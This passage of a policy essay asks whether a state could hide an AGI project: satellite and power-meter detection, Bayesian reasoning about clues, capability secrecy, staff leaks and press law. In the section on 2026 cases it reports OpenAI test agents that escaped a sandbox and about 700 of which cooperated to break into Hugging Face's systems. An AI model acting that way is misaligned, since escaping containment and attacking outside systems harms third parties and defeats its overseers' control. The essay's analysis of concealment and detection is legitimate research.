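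Whether this works depends on what a finished model can do when it leaves the company. If a model needs a lot of adaptation before it is militarily useful, most of the sensitive knowledge is in the last steps, which the government can protect. But AGI would, by definition, already be highly capable when it left the company, so it would be dangerous in a rival's hands before anyone adapted it. The last step that matters would then be the training run, which needs the enormous site.

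The company and some of its staff and customers would also know what its model could do. A government that relied on commercial training could hide how it used AGI, but it could not easily keep AGI itself secret. The argument seems right for a project meant only to develop secret military applications, but it doesn't help much if the government wants to be the only owner of AGI.

### Would a rival notice?

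The best-known argument that rivals would notice a state AGI project comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine the United States using emergency powers to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence. They say satellites could easily observe the compound, which "would inevitably raise alarm".

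*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would expect the project to end in either overwhelming American power or an AI that nobody controlled, and would try to prevent both rather than wait to see who won. It would first learn of the project through spies. It could then interfere with the training run through insiders or hackers, attack the cooling or power systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

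The argument's first step, that satellites would find the compound, is very strong. A new desert site full of AI chips would be far larger than the sites outsiders might miss. But the imagined project has also declared its goal, superintelligence, so a rival that has heard the announcement doesn't need to guess what the buildings are for. The argument therefore applies less to a project whose government says nothing, or says that the site belongs to a cloud company.

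Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept elsewhere that rivals may have trouble telling one kind of AI site from another. They want countries to allow inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. Inspections would matter much less if satellite pictures could show the difference. They also recommend building large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack wouldn't endanger cities. If companies followed that advice, a compound in the desert would look less unusual.

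They argue more convincingly that one unknown flaw in a workplace messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A rival that could read the researchers' messages wouldn't need to infer a site's purpose from how it looks from above. Similarly, the Soviets learned the purpose of the American wartime factories from people such as Fuchs. A state project would probably have better security than most companies do now, but it would have to maintain that security for years against some of the best hackers in the world.

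So Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that a major rival would become suspicious, but they may be wrong about how much it could learn from the buildings alone. What the buildings reveal matters less if suspicion is enough to trigger sabotage. They write that a state should expect an attack if any rival merely believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. Stalin's inaction over the Manhattan Project is weak evidence against this, because he was fighting Germany at the time and the United States was his ally.

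### Telling training from serving

An outsider might learn something about a site's purpose from the kind of computing it does. A data center can train new models or run finished ones to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference or serving. A site that only trained models would be a better candidate for a secret AGI project than one that served millions of customers, although commercial labs have training sites too.

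Hourly electricity records give some indication of whether a site is training AI models or serving them to users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a research review, describes training as similar to a large, fairly steady industrial load, because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months. Power use for serving varies with the number of requests and how much work each one takes. But a smelter or a chemical plant also draws power steadily, and a site that did both training and serving would be hard to classify.

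A faster meter can help distinguish training from serving. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. They use roughly 30 percent less power during the pause, so the whole site's electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive at random and the system constantly adds and removes them.

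Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect the pulse of a training run. The pulse is hard to detect because its rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network connection slows down. They adapted a method from gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes. A simpler test, which looked for a signal at one fixed frequency, detected 98 percent of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 59 percent after a small drift.

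Kimpson and colleagues' method caught at least 96 percent of training runs at every amount of drift they tried, using five minutes of data each time. They set it to give a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods when the site was mostly serving users. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site that mostly serves users would set it off about three times a day. An inspector would have to combine the results of many periods before accusing anyone, as the researchers do in a later test.

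These results come from simulations in which the operator did not try to hide. The researchers used their own model of serving, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center with thousands of chips. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, and so can some ordinary AI work, such as running a large batch of evaluations.

The biggest limitation for a rival watching from abroad is access. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent, and hourly utility records contain 7,200 times fewer readings than the minimum. The meter also has to be on the site's own supply, so that other customers' power use doesn't drown out the signal. An inspector could install one under a treaty, but a government with a secret project would be very unlikely to let one in.

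Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying the work from measures such as power use would probably be difficult if the operator was a determined state. They were more hopeful if inspectors could also see the code for a while. The newer simulations make the technical part look easier, but inspectors would still need the state's cooperation.

Network traffic reveals even less from outside. The heavy traffic in a training run is between chips exchanging results, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten it stays on the data center's internal network. Downloads of data and software come from outside, but they are small and irregular enough to give only a weak signal. A lack of customer traffic might be a more useful clue. A huge site with hardly any connections to customers is probably not serving the public, though it could still be an ordinary company's training site.

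### How much would one clue tell an analyst?

All of these clues are ambiguous, and it is easy to overestimate the probability of something rare after seeing an ambiguous clue. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a country has 100 similar AI sites, and an analyst knows that exactly one belongs to a secret state project but not which one. Each site then starts with a probability of 1 percent. The analyst looks for a sign, such as the lack of any identifiable commercial customer. Suppose a state site has an 80 percent chance of showing this sign and an ordinary site has a 5 percent chance, which makes the sign 16 times as likely at a state site.

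If she checks all 100, she should expect 0.8 hits from the state's site and 4.95 from the 99 ordinary ones (5 percent of 99). The probability that a particular site with the sign is the secret one is therefore 0.8 divided by 5.75, or about 14 percent. That is much higher than the 1 percent she started with, but the site is still probably ordinary.

A second sign, equally good and independent of the first, makes the secret site much easier to identify. The probability that the state's site shows both signs is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. For an ordinary site it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, so the expected number of false hits among 99 ordinary sites is about 0.25. The probability that a site with both signs is the secret one is therefore 0.64 divided by 0.89, or about 72 percent. A third such sign would raise it to about 98 percent.

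The two signs may not be independent. Suppose the second is guards with military training. A defense contractor's ordinary data center might have both those guards and a customer it won't name, for the same reason. If half of the ordinary sites that show the first sign also show the second, the probability rises only from 14 to about 21 percent. An analyst who treated the signs as independent would greatly overestimate it.

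The analyst also knew from the start that a secret site existed, which real analysts wouldn't know. If she thought there was only a 10 percent chance that one existed, she would give a site with one sign a less than 2 percent chance of being the secret one, and a site with two independent signs about a 20 percent chance. Her estimates would also be lower if there were more ordinary sites. With one secret site among 350, they would be about 4 percent after one sign and 42 percent after two.

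A government that wants to hide the purpose of its site therefore benefits from every similar site that a company builds. The greatest threat to its secrecy is a combination of different kinds of evidence, such as unusual ownership and a report from someone who works there. One good human source could outweigh all the other evidence, because the chance that an ordinary site would produce a credible employee's account of a hidden purpose is much less than 5 percent.

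The companies whose sites provide the cover would carry some of the risk. In the original example, a rival frightened enough to sabotage any site with a 14 percent chance of being the secret one would hit an ordinary data center about six times out of seven.

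## Could a state hide how far its AGI work has got?

An analyst who identified the secret site would still not know whether the people inside had built AGI, were years away from it or had just wasted six months on a failed training run. To judge the project's progress, the analyst would need to know whether the goal is feasible, what the best system can do now, and when the government will use it. A state could hide some of these things much more easily than others.

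In 1945 the valuable secret was that the bomb would work. After the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it, Heisenberg redid his calculations and Stalin set up a full-scale program.

### Whether it can be done

A state AGI project would struggle to keep the feasibility of AGI secret, because private companies have already revealed most of that secret. The firms that built Oak Ridge didn't publicize its purpose, but OpenAI publicly describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It also sometimes announces what a model has achieved before letting anyone else use it.

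On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI said one reason for publishing was to let the world know how fast AI was progressing, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would have suppressed such an announcement.

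A rumor helped start the work. On September 1, OpenAI's staff heard that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. They set their new model to work on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after launching the first agents, which are copies of the model working on a task by themselves, they had the Navier–Stokes result.

The rumor was wrong. OpenAI later realized that it was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI also credits a sudden improvement in its model, so it might have tried even without the rumor. Still, the episode resembles Heisenberg's second attempt at his calculations. News that someone has solved a problem gives others a good reason to try harder at it, even if the news later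 proves false.

A state could hide whether today's methods lead all the way to AGI. No published result shows that they do, so a government that reached AGI first would know something its rivals could only suspect. But that secret would be less useful than the one Groves had. Companies keep announcing much stronger AI, so a rival's experts could hardly dismiss it the way the German army dismissed a wartime bomb.

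### What the best system can do now

An AI's current capability may be easier to hide than the building that houses it, because engineers can install a better model by replacing a file of weights, without changing the roof, fences or cooling equipment. OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on August 28 and had the solution on September 5. Satellite images from those eight days would not have shown this progress.

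Outsiders have known for more than a year that AI companies' best internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. In July 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI had no plans to release it for months. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes another internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems that February. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. The public learned about these models because OpenAI chose to talk about them, but a government could keep its models secret.

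The people in charge of a project may not know exactly how far it has got either. OpenAI's September 21 statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, says that the new model's rate of progress surprised the company's own mathematicians.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of its models' log-perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next token (a word or part of one). A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text the model has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

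GPT-4, released in 2023, scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this is like giving the right token a probability of about 40 percent each time. A recent model scored about 0.76, or 47 percent. This small change in score came with a huge change in ability. GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps, while the recent model answered long-standing mathematical questions one after another, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes.

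Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So a spy who stole a state project's internal charts could still misjudge what the next model would do, as could the official assigned to read them.

### Why chips give only a rough answer

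Outsiders can estimate fairly well how many chips a known site holds, but they would find it much harder to infer from that number what a model trained there can do.

One difficulty is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it.

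An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose an analyst knows that a project has a million H100-equivalents. She thinks that between 20 and 80 percent of them are working on the main training run, and that the project's methods are between one and four times as efficient as published ones. Her low estimate of effective compute is 200,000 H100-equivalents (1 million × 0.2 × 1). Her high estimate is 3.2 million (1 million × 0.8 × 4), which is 16 times as much.

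That 16-fold range is wide by the industry's own standards. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests of a model every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested after fourfold and sixfold increases, respectively. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so even if the analyst knew the exact number of chips, the range would still span four rounds of OpenAI's tests.

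The chips may also be doing something other than training. The OpenAI group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once, and the whole effort produced about 130 billion tokens of output. The same model later produced hundreds of other results that each needed, on average, about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. Without a meter on the site, an outsider would struggle to tell this work from training.

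Failures would be just as hard to see. A training run that ends in a useless model draws as much power as a successful one. Developers might also leave a finished model unused, or delay a new run, because they couldn't control the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work in 2026 to improve safety.

Estimates of a country's compute are most useful for ruling out a leading AGI project. A country with a few thousand chips is very unlikely to be training a model that rivals those of companies with a million. But if two projects are of similar size, chip counts won't show which one is ahead.

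### Detecting the research itself

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check for violations of a future ban on research into stronger AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such a ban. One of the three kinds of cheater he considers is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, run by a state with good security.

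Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The work took around 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 times as many. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world, and he calls such clusters "effectively undetectable".

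But small experiments are not enough to build AGI. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at large scale, and some of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A project has to test its ideas on big clusters before it can rely on them, and those tests make the project easier to find. So a state could hide the early research almost perfectly, but would expose itself more as it got closer to a finished model.

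Eight of the 28 methods Scher lists for checking compliance are for covert projects. Most of these are ways of getting the truth out of people, such as interviews, polygraphs and sting operations. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best. Another method is to test models for unexplained improvements, but inspectors would need access to the model, so it can't work if the whole project is secret.

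He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the chips and data centers have a noticeable physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips. For now, research also needs people with rare skills. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to watch. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project would need only compute. Watching researchers, the best way to find such a project, would then become less effective at about the time the project's progress sped up.

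Scher assumes that countries have signed a treaty that gives inspectors rights and potential informants somewhere to report. Without a treaty, a rival would have only its spies and whatever it could see from outside.

### Signs of progress visible from outside

A halt in publication is the sign with the best record, since it helped convince Flerov that the Americans were working on a bomb. It would be much weaker evidence today, because the leading laboratories already withhold so much of their work. Hindustan Times notes that companies usually treat measurements like Pachocki's as trade secrets, and that figures from OpenAI's competitors aren't available. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result in 2025, it didn't share the technical details.

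The claim that silence is weaker evidence now is an untested inference from how companies behave. Some invented numbers show how large the difference might be. Suppose an analyst in 1942 thought there was a 10 percent chance of a secret project. If the journals would go quiet 95 percent of the time with a secret project and 5 percent of the time without one, their silence should raise her estimate to about 68 percent. Now suppose that an AI laboratory would keep its best methods to itself 80 percent of the time even without a state project. If the other numbers stay the same, silence raises the estimate only from 10 to about 12 percent.

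Analysts would learn more from a change in behavior than from silence itself. If a company that announced mathematical results every month stopped, they would wonder why, though it might only have changed its publicity policy. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on measurements and limits. If they did, a laboratory that stopped reporting would stand out, and analysts could learn something from its silence, though less than Flerov did from the silence he noticed.

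Researchers disappearing from public view would be a better clue than missing papers. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would be about one percent of a field of tens of thousands, but it would include many of the best-known researchers. If 50 of them stopped giving talks and posting online in the same month, their colleagues would notice. A gradual departure would be harder to spot, because people who join AI companies often stop publishing anyway.

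Unusual hiring is a less useful sign of a hidden project. A state project would want secure offices, rented chips and people with security clearances, and Scher suggests that financial intelligence could detect some of this. But defense contractors hire cleared engineers all the time, and a project that took over an existing company would already have most of the staff it needed.

Outsiders could also try to estimate the gap between a company's released and unreleased models, but they can see only the released ones. If a company's computing capacity kept doubling while its products hardly improved, an analyst might suspect that it was hiding better models. But its research might also have stalled, or it might have decided that its new models were too expensive to sell or unsafe.

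Effects in the world are the most convincing sign, because they come from the system itself. A proof that nobody could find for decades, or a cyberattack of a new kind, shows that somebody has a very capable model. These signs arrive late, though, and a government can suppress many of them, for example by not publishing the proof. But if Chessen and Martell are right that a country gains from AGI by using it widely, a government that hid its system completely would give up most of the benefit.

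### What outsiders learned in 2026

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how the abilities of unreleased models become known. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

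The second case is the unreleased mathematical model. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model and sorted them into 372 families of related results. The table also includes a later article from the news site Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
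| July 16 | The public | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face | The victim |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Its own agents had probably done it | Its own investigation |
| August 26 | The public | How the agents had cooperated | OpenAI and outside investigators |
| September 1 | OpenAI staff | A garbled version of two mathematicians' unpublished work | Rumor |
| September 8 | The public | An unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
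| September 21 | The public | It had solved more than 100 other problems | OpenAI |
| October 6 | The public | The text of 722 manuscripts | OpenAI |
| November 24 | The public | OpenAI and Anthropic both had far stronger models than they sold | More than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios |

The dates for the attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face told the public about it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Even strict secrecy at OpenAI could not have prevented this, because Hugging Face had no obligation to keep quiet. The Manhattan Project did not face this risk, because uranium could not attack an outside organization on its own.

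A state could try to prevent such incidents by keeping its agents off the internet. The research could continue, since the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem read a stored copy of the web. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been working in a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and got out. The victim could report a break-in, but OpenAI itself traced the attack to its agents, and an intelligence agency that made the same discovery about its own system would not announce it.

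The mathematical case is different, because OpenAI controlled almost everything the public learned. OpenAI released the manuscripts 39 days after training began, and could have waited for years. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose the model's name. It also withheld the prompts and the amount of compute used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

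Proofs are unusually good evidence of ability because outsiders can check them without access to the model. OpenAI released many of these in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The company acknowledges that others may contain errors. The proofs that hold up show what the model could do by October, but not whether it could do more.

The published figures don't establish how good the model is either. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems but released only the results it considered significant enough, so dividing the number of released results by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI said that nearly all the papers came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

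Publishing the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof also revealed surprisingly little about method. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believed the proof was correct said they had learned very little from it. A government could release a result like this to impress a rival without explaining the mathematics or the model.

### When it will be used

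The first atomic test came 21 days before the first atomic bombing. A spy who learned the test date in advance, as Fuchs did, could tell Moscow roughly when to expect the weapon.

AI models have no date comparable to that of the Trinity test, and there may be no agreed moment at which a model becomes AGI. OpenAI was still training its new model when it put the agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and it gave them a further-trained version partway through. A state could likewise start using a system for code-breaking or weapons research long before anyone declared it finished.

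The timing of a model's use is probably the easiest part of progress to hide, because it depends on decisions that a few officials may not have made yet. Even a rival that knew exactly what the model could do might guess the timing wrong, since the officials could wait for safety tests or use the model at once for fear that the rival was about to use its own.

### A takeover behind a working product

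People would notice if the government took over a company whose chatbot had more than a billion weekly users. Anthropic, for example, is now listed on the stock market, so seizing it would involve its shareholders and very likely the courts.

The government might achieve something close to nationalization without owning the company. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might be able to stop all large training runs outside its own project by claiming the necessary chips. She adds that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

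The company could then keep selling its chatbot and releasing new versions while reserving its best model for the state. Outsiders would see that the company was holding something back, but they would expect that, because companies do it for their own reasons.

OpenAI's behavior in November 2026 makes it more plausible that a state could hide its progress toward AGI. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on November 17 and a version for everyday conversation six days later, but kept its much stronger systems internal. Mills reports that some people in the industry want to make this permanent for safety reasons, with companies keeping their best models to themselves and selling narrower products for business and science. If companies adopted that policy, a state project could use it as a ready-made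 cover story.

The argument holds only if the product line could keep up with companies the government didn't control, some of them in China, while sharing chips and researchers with the secret project. If it fell behind, customers would leave and analysts would ask what all those chips were for. The government could reduce the competition by taking control of every large American laboratory, but that would be much harder to do quietly.

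It also assumes that the products would reveal nothing. In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said that the olympiad model and ChatGPT agent, a product already on sale, came from the same training system. A rival that tested every new release could reasonably guess the methods behind it. The company could avoid this by selling only models built with older methods, but its products would then fall behind even faster.

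The cover might hide the best model's abilities for some months. It could last years only if the staff kept quiet, but in 2026 more than two dozen people discussed the unreleased models with Mills, while the gap was still only a commercial secret. A state could threaten its staff with much worse than losing their jobs, but they would also have a more serious reason to talk.

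## Could a government keep staff and press silent today?

Most of the 125,000 people working on the Manhattan Project in mid-1944 couldn't reveal its purpose because nobody had told them what it was. A state AGI project would depend much more on people choosing to keep quiet, because thousands of its staff would have to know the goal and many others could guess it.

### How many people would know?

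For a project the size of Berg and Ho's, spread over seven one-gigawatt sites, a rough estimate might look like this:

| Group | People | Must they know the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 300 | Yes |
| Other engineers, testers and security staff | 3,000 | Hard to avoid |
| Officials and briefed legislators | 200 | Yes |
| Data center operators | 2,000 | No |
| Builders | 35,000 | No |
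| Chip and equipment makers | Over 100,000 | No |

The first row is based on Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred. The builders' row assumes 5,000 workers at each site, and TSMC alone accounts for most of the last row. The other rows are guesses, and each could be off by a factor of two or three. Without the chipmakers, who mostly serve other customers, about 40,000 people would work on the project, and about 3,500 of them would have to know its goal.

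The other 37,000 would know more than the operators at Y-12 did. An electrician who installs racks of Nvidia chips knows that the building is for AI, though he might not know that the government is the customer.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many people know the goal. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of telling a reporter in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody talks that year is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of people, which is about 3 percent for 3,500 people and 74 percent for 300.

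Real leaks aren't independent, since one scandal could push several people to talk at once. Editors might also not believe the first person to talk. The Manhattan Project leaked many times, but the public still didn't learn about the bomb.

### Why researchers are hard to keep apart

Groves could divide up a uranium plant because one team could run the magnets without understanding the chemistry. Training an AI model is harder to divide. The data, the model's design and the software that runs the chips all affect one another, so someone trying to fix a failing training run may need to look at all three. And unlike calutron operators, who could not try out the bomb, engineers who write code with their company's newest models all day will soon know how good those models are.

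Technical ideas are also easy to leak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the firm Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Current and former lab researchers generally believed that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris were hearing about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were only independent researchers with friends in the industry.

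Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are enormous files that few people need to access. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of weight security, as saying that most of the work in a lab doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. The strictest rules would apply only to small groups, so a project might guard its weights about as closely as Groves guarded his uranium. Its staff could still reveal its methods in conversation.

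If the project applied strict rules to everyone, it would lose some of its best people. A senior researcher at one lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers came from abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. A standard government background check can take months or years, and investigators may be unable to complete one for someone who spent their whole early life in China.

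Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris are more hopeful, because many researchers see superintelligence as a calling and might put up with a lot to take part. Some surely would, but Oppenheimer recruited during a world war, and his physicists had no startups to join instead.

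### Could AI replace the people who know?

AI may eventually do the research itself, leaving the government fewer staff to keep silent. In the invented example, cutting the number of people who knew about the project from 3,500 to 300 made a year without a leak about 25 times as likely.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

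Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used its own models to make the September ratings. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Handing a share of the work to AI also doesn't translate directly into an equal cut in staff. If 1,000 researchers handed over 26 percent of a fixed amount of work, the project would still need 740 of them, and it would have to hand over 90 percent to get down to 100. A project in a race would probably keep everyone and do more research.

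Other evidence suggests that people are still needed for judgment. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI development.

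A state project starting now would still need thousands of informed people, though one starting in a few years might not. AI could also make it easier to watch the remaining staff. When OpenAI found a hidden recorder in its offices in September 2026, it used its own models to work out which employee had planted it, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). A government could have a model read every message its staff sent.

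### What the government can make secret

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel "Restricted Data" from the moment it arises. People often call it "born secret" because the rule covers even what a private citizen works out at home.

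No such category exists for AI. A model's answer about how to build a nuclear bomb could count as Restricted Data, but the model's weights and training code ordinarily would not. The ATOMIC Act, a bill from July 2026, would have the Energy Department test whether the largest developers' models can generate sensitive nuclear information, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. As described there, the bill wouldn't make AI research secret.

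Congress could try to extend the born-secret rule to AI, but it would have to define which research is dangerous. The methods for training an AGI may be much the same as those for training a chatbot. A broad definition would expose thousands of engineers at ordinary companies to prosecution, while narrowing it to protect them could leave out the next breakthrough. Congress didn't have this problem in 1946, because there was no commercial nuclear industry yet.

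Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a president can't use it to make a private lab's research secret. He can, however, classify work that the lab does for the government under contract. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects would therefore also be a practical way to bring a company's research under secrecy law.

People who get security clearances sign lifelong agreements not to disclose classified information. The Espionage Act also covers people who never signed anything. It allows up to ten years in prison for willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it, and much heavier sentences for giving it to a foreign government.

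Patent law is less useful. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order inventors not to disclose an invention, even if they developed it without government money. Thousands of these orders are in force. But they apply to patent applications, so AI companies can avoid them by keeping training methods as trade secrets.

The government has also obtained some secrecy through pressure. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release.

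In June, an executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a process for examining models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House then decided to keep the resulting framework secret. De Mooy thinks the companies have gone along because resisting would probably hurt them more. They had reason to worry, because an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

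Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. But reporters quickly found out that it existed, who was in charge of it and roughly what companies were asked to do, so the White House kept only the details secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the government may not have much to hide yet.

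### Stopping a newspaper

The wartime press code was voluntary, and two famous court cases would make it harder for a president to force newspapers to keep a secret today.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, a former defense analyst, had copied. The Nixon administration got a court to halt publication for about two weeks. The Supreme Court then ruled six to three against the administration, holding that it hadn't overcome the "heavy presumption" against stopping publication in advance. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

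The government had a stronger case in March 1979, when it asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act, partly because he feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. His order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed an amateur researcher's letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

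Courts would probably allow the press to report that a secret AGI project existed, as they did the Pentagon Papers. Such a report would embarrass the government and might help a rival, but the government would struggle to show that it would cause immediate and irreparable damage. An article explaining the project's training methods would be closer to the *Progressive* case, but the judge would have no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. The government would have its best case against someone publishing the model's weights, but a court order would be useless once people had copied them to servers abroad.

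The government can also prosecute the source after publication. It charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, but a judge threw out the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. No American newspaper has been convicted under that law for publishing secrets.

News organizations sometimes still hold a story when the government asks. The *New York Times* held its story about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for about a year at the Bush administration's request, then published it in December 2005. But a president who wanted silence about an AGI project would also have to persuade foreign newspapers, newsletter writers and anyone who might post about it on social media.

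### Would the staff want to keep quiet?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier AI development, as quoted by Fist and colleagues. Signing a public letter is very different from leaking a secret, and some signers might even welcome a cautious state project, since they were asking governments to get involved. But a secret project racing China would have to recruit from a field in which over a thousand people had publicly said the work should be paced.

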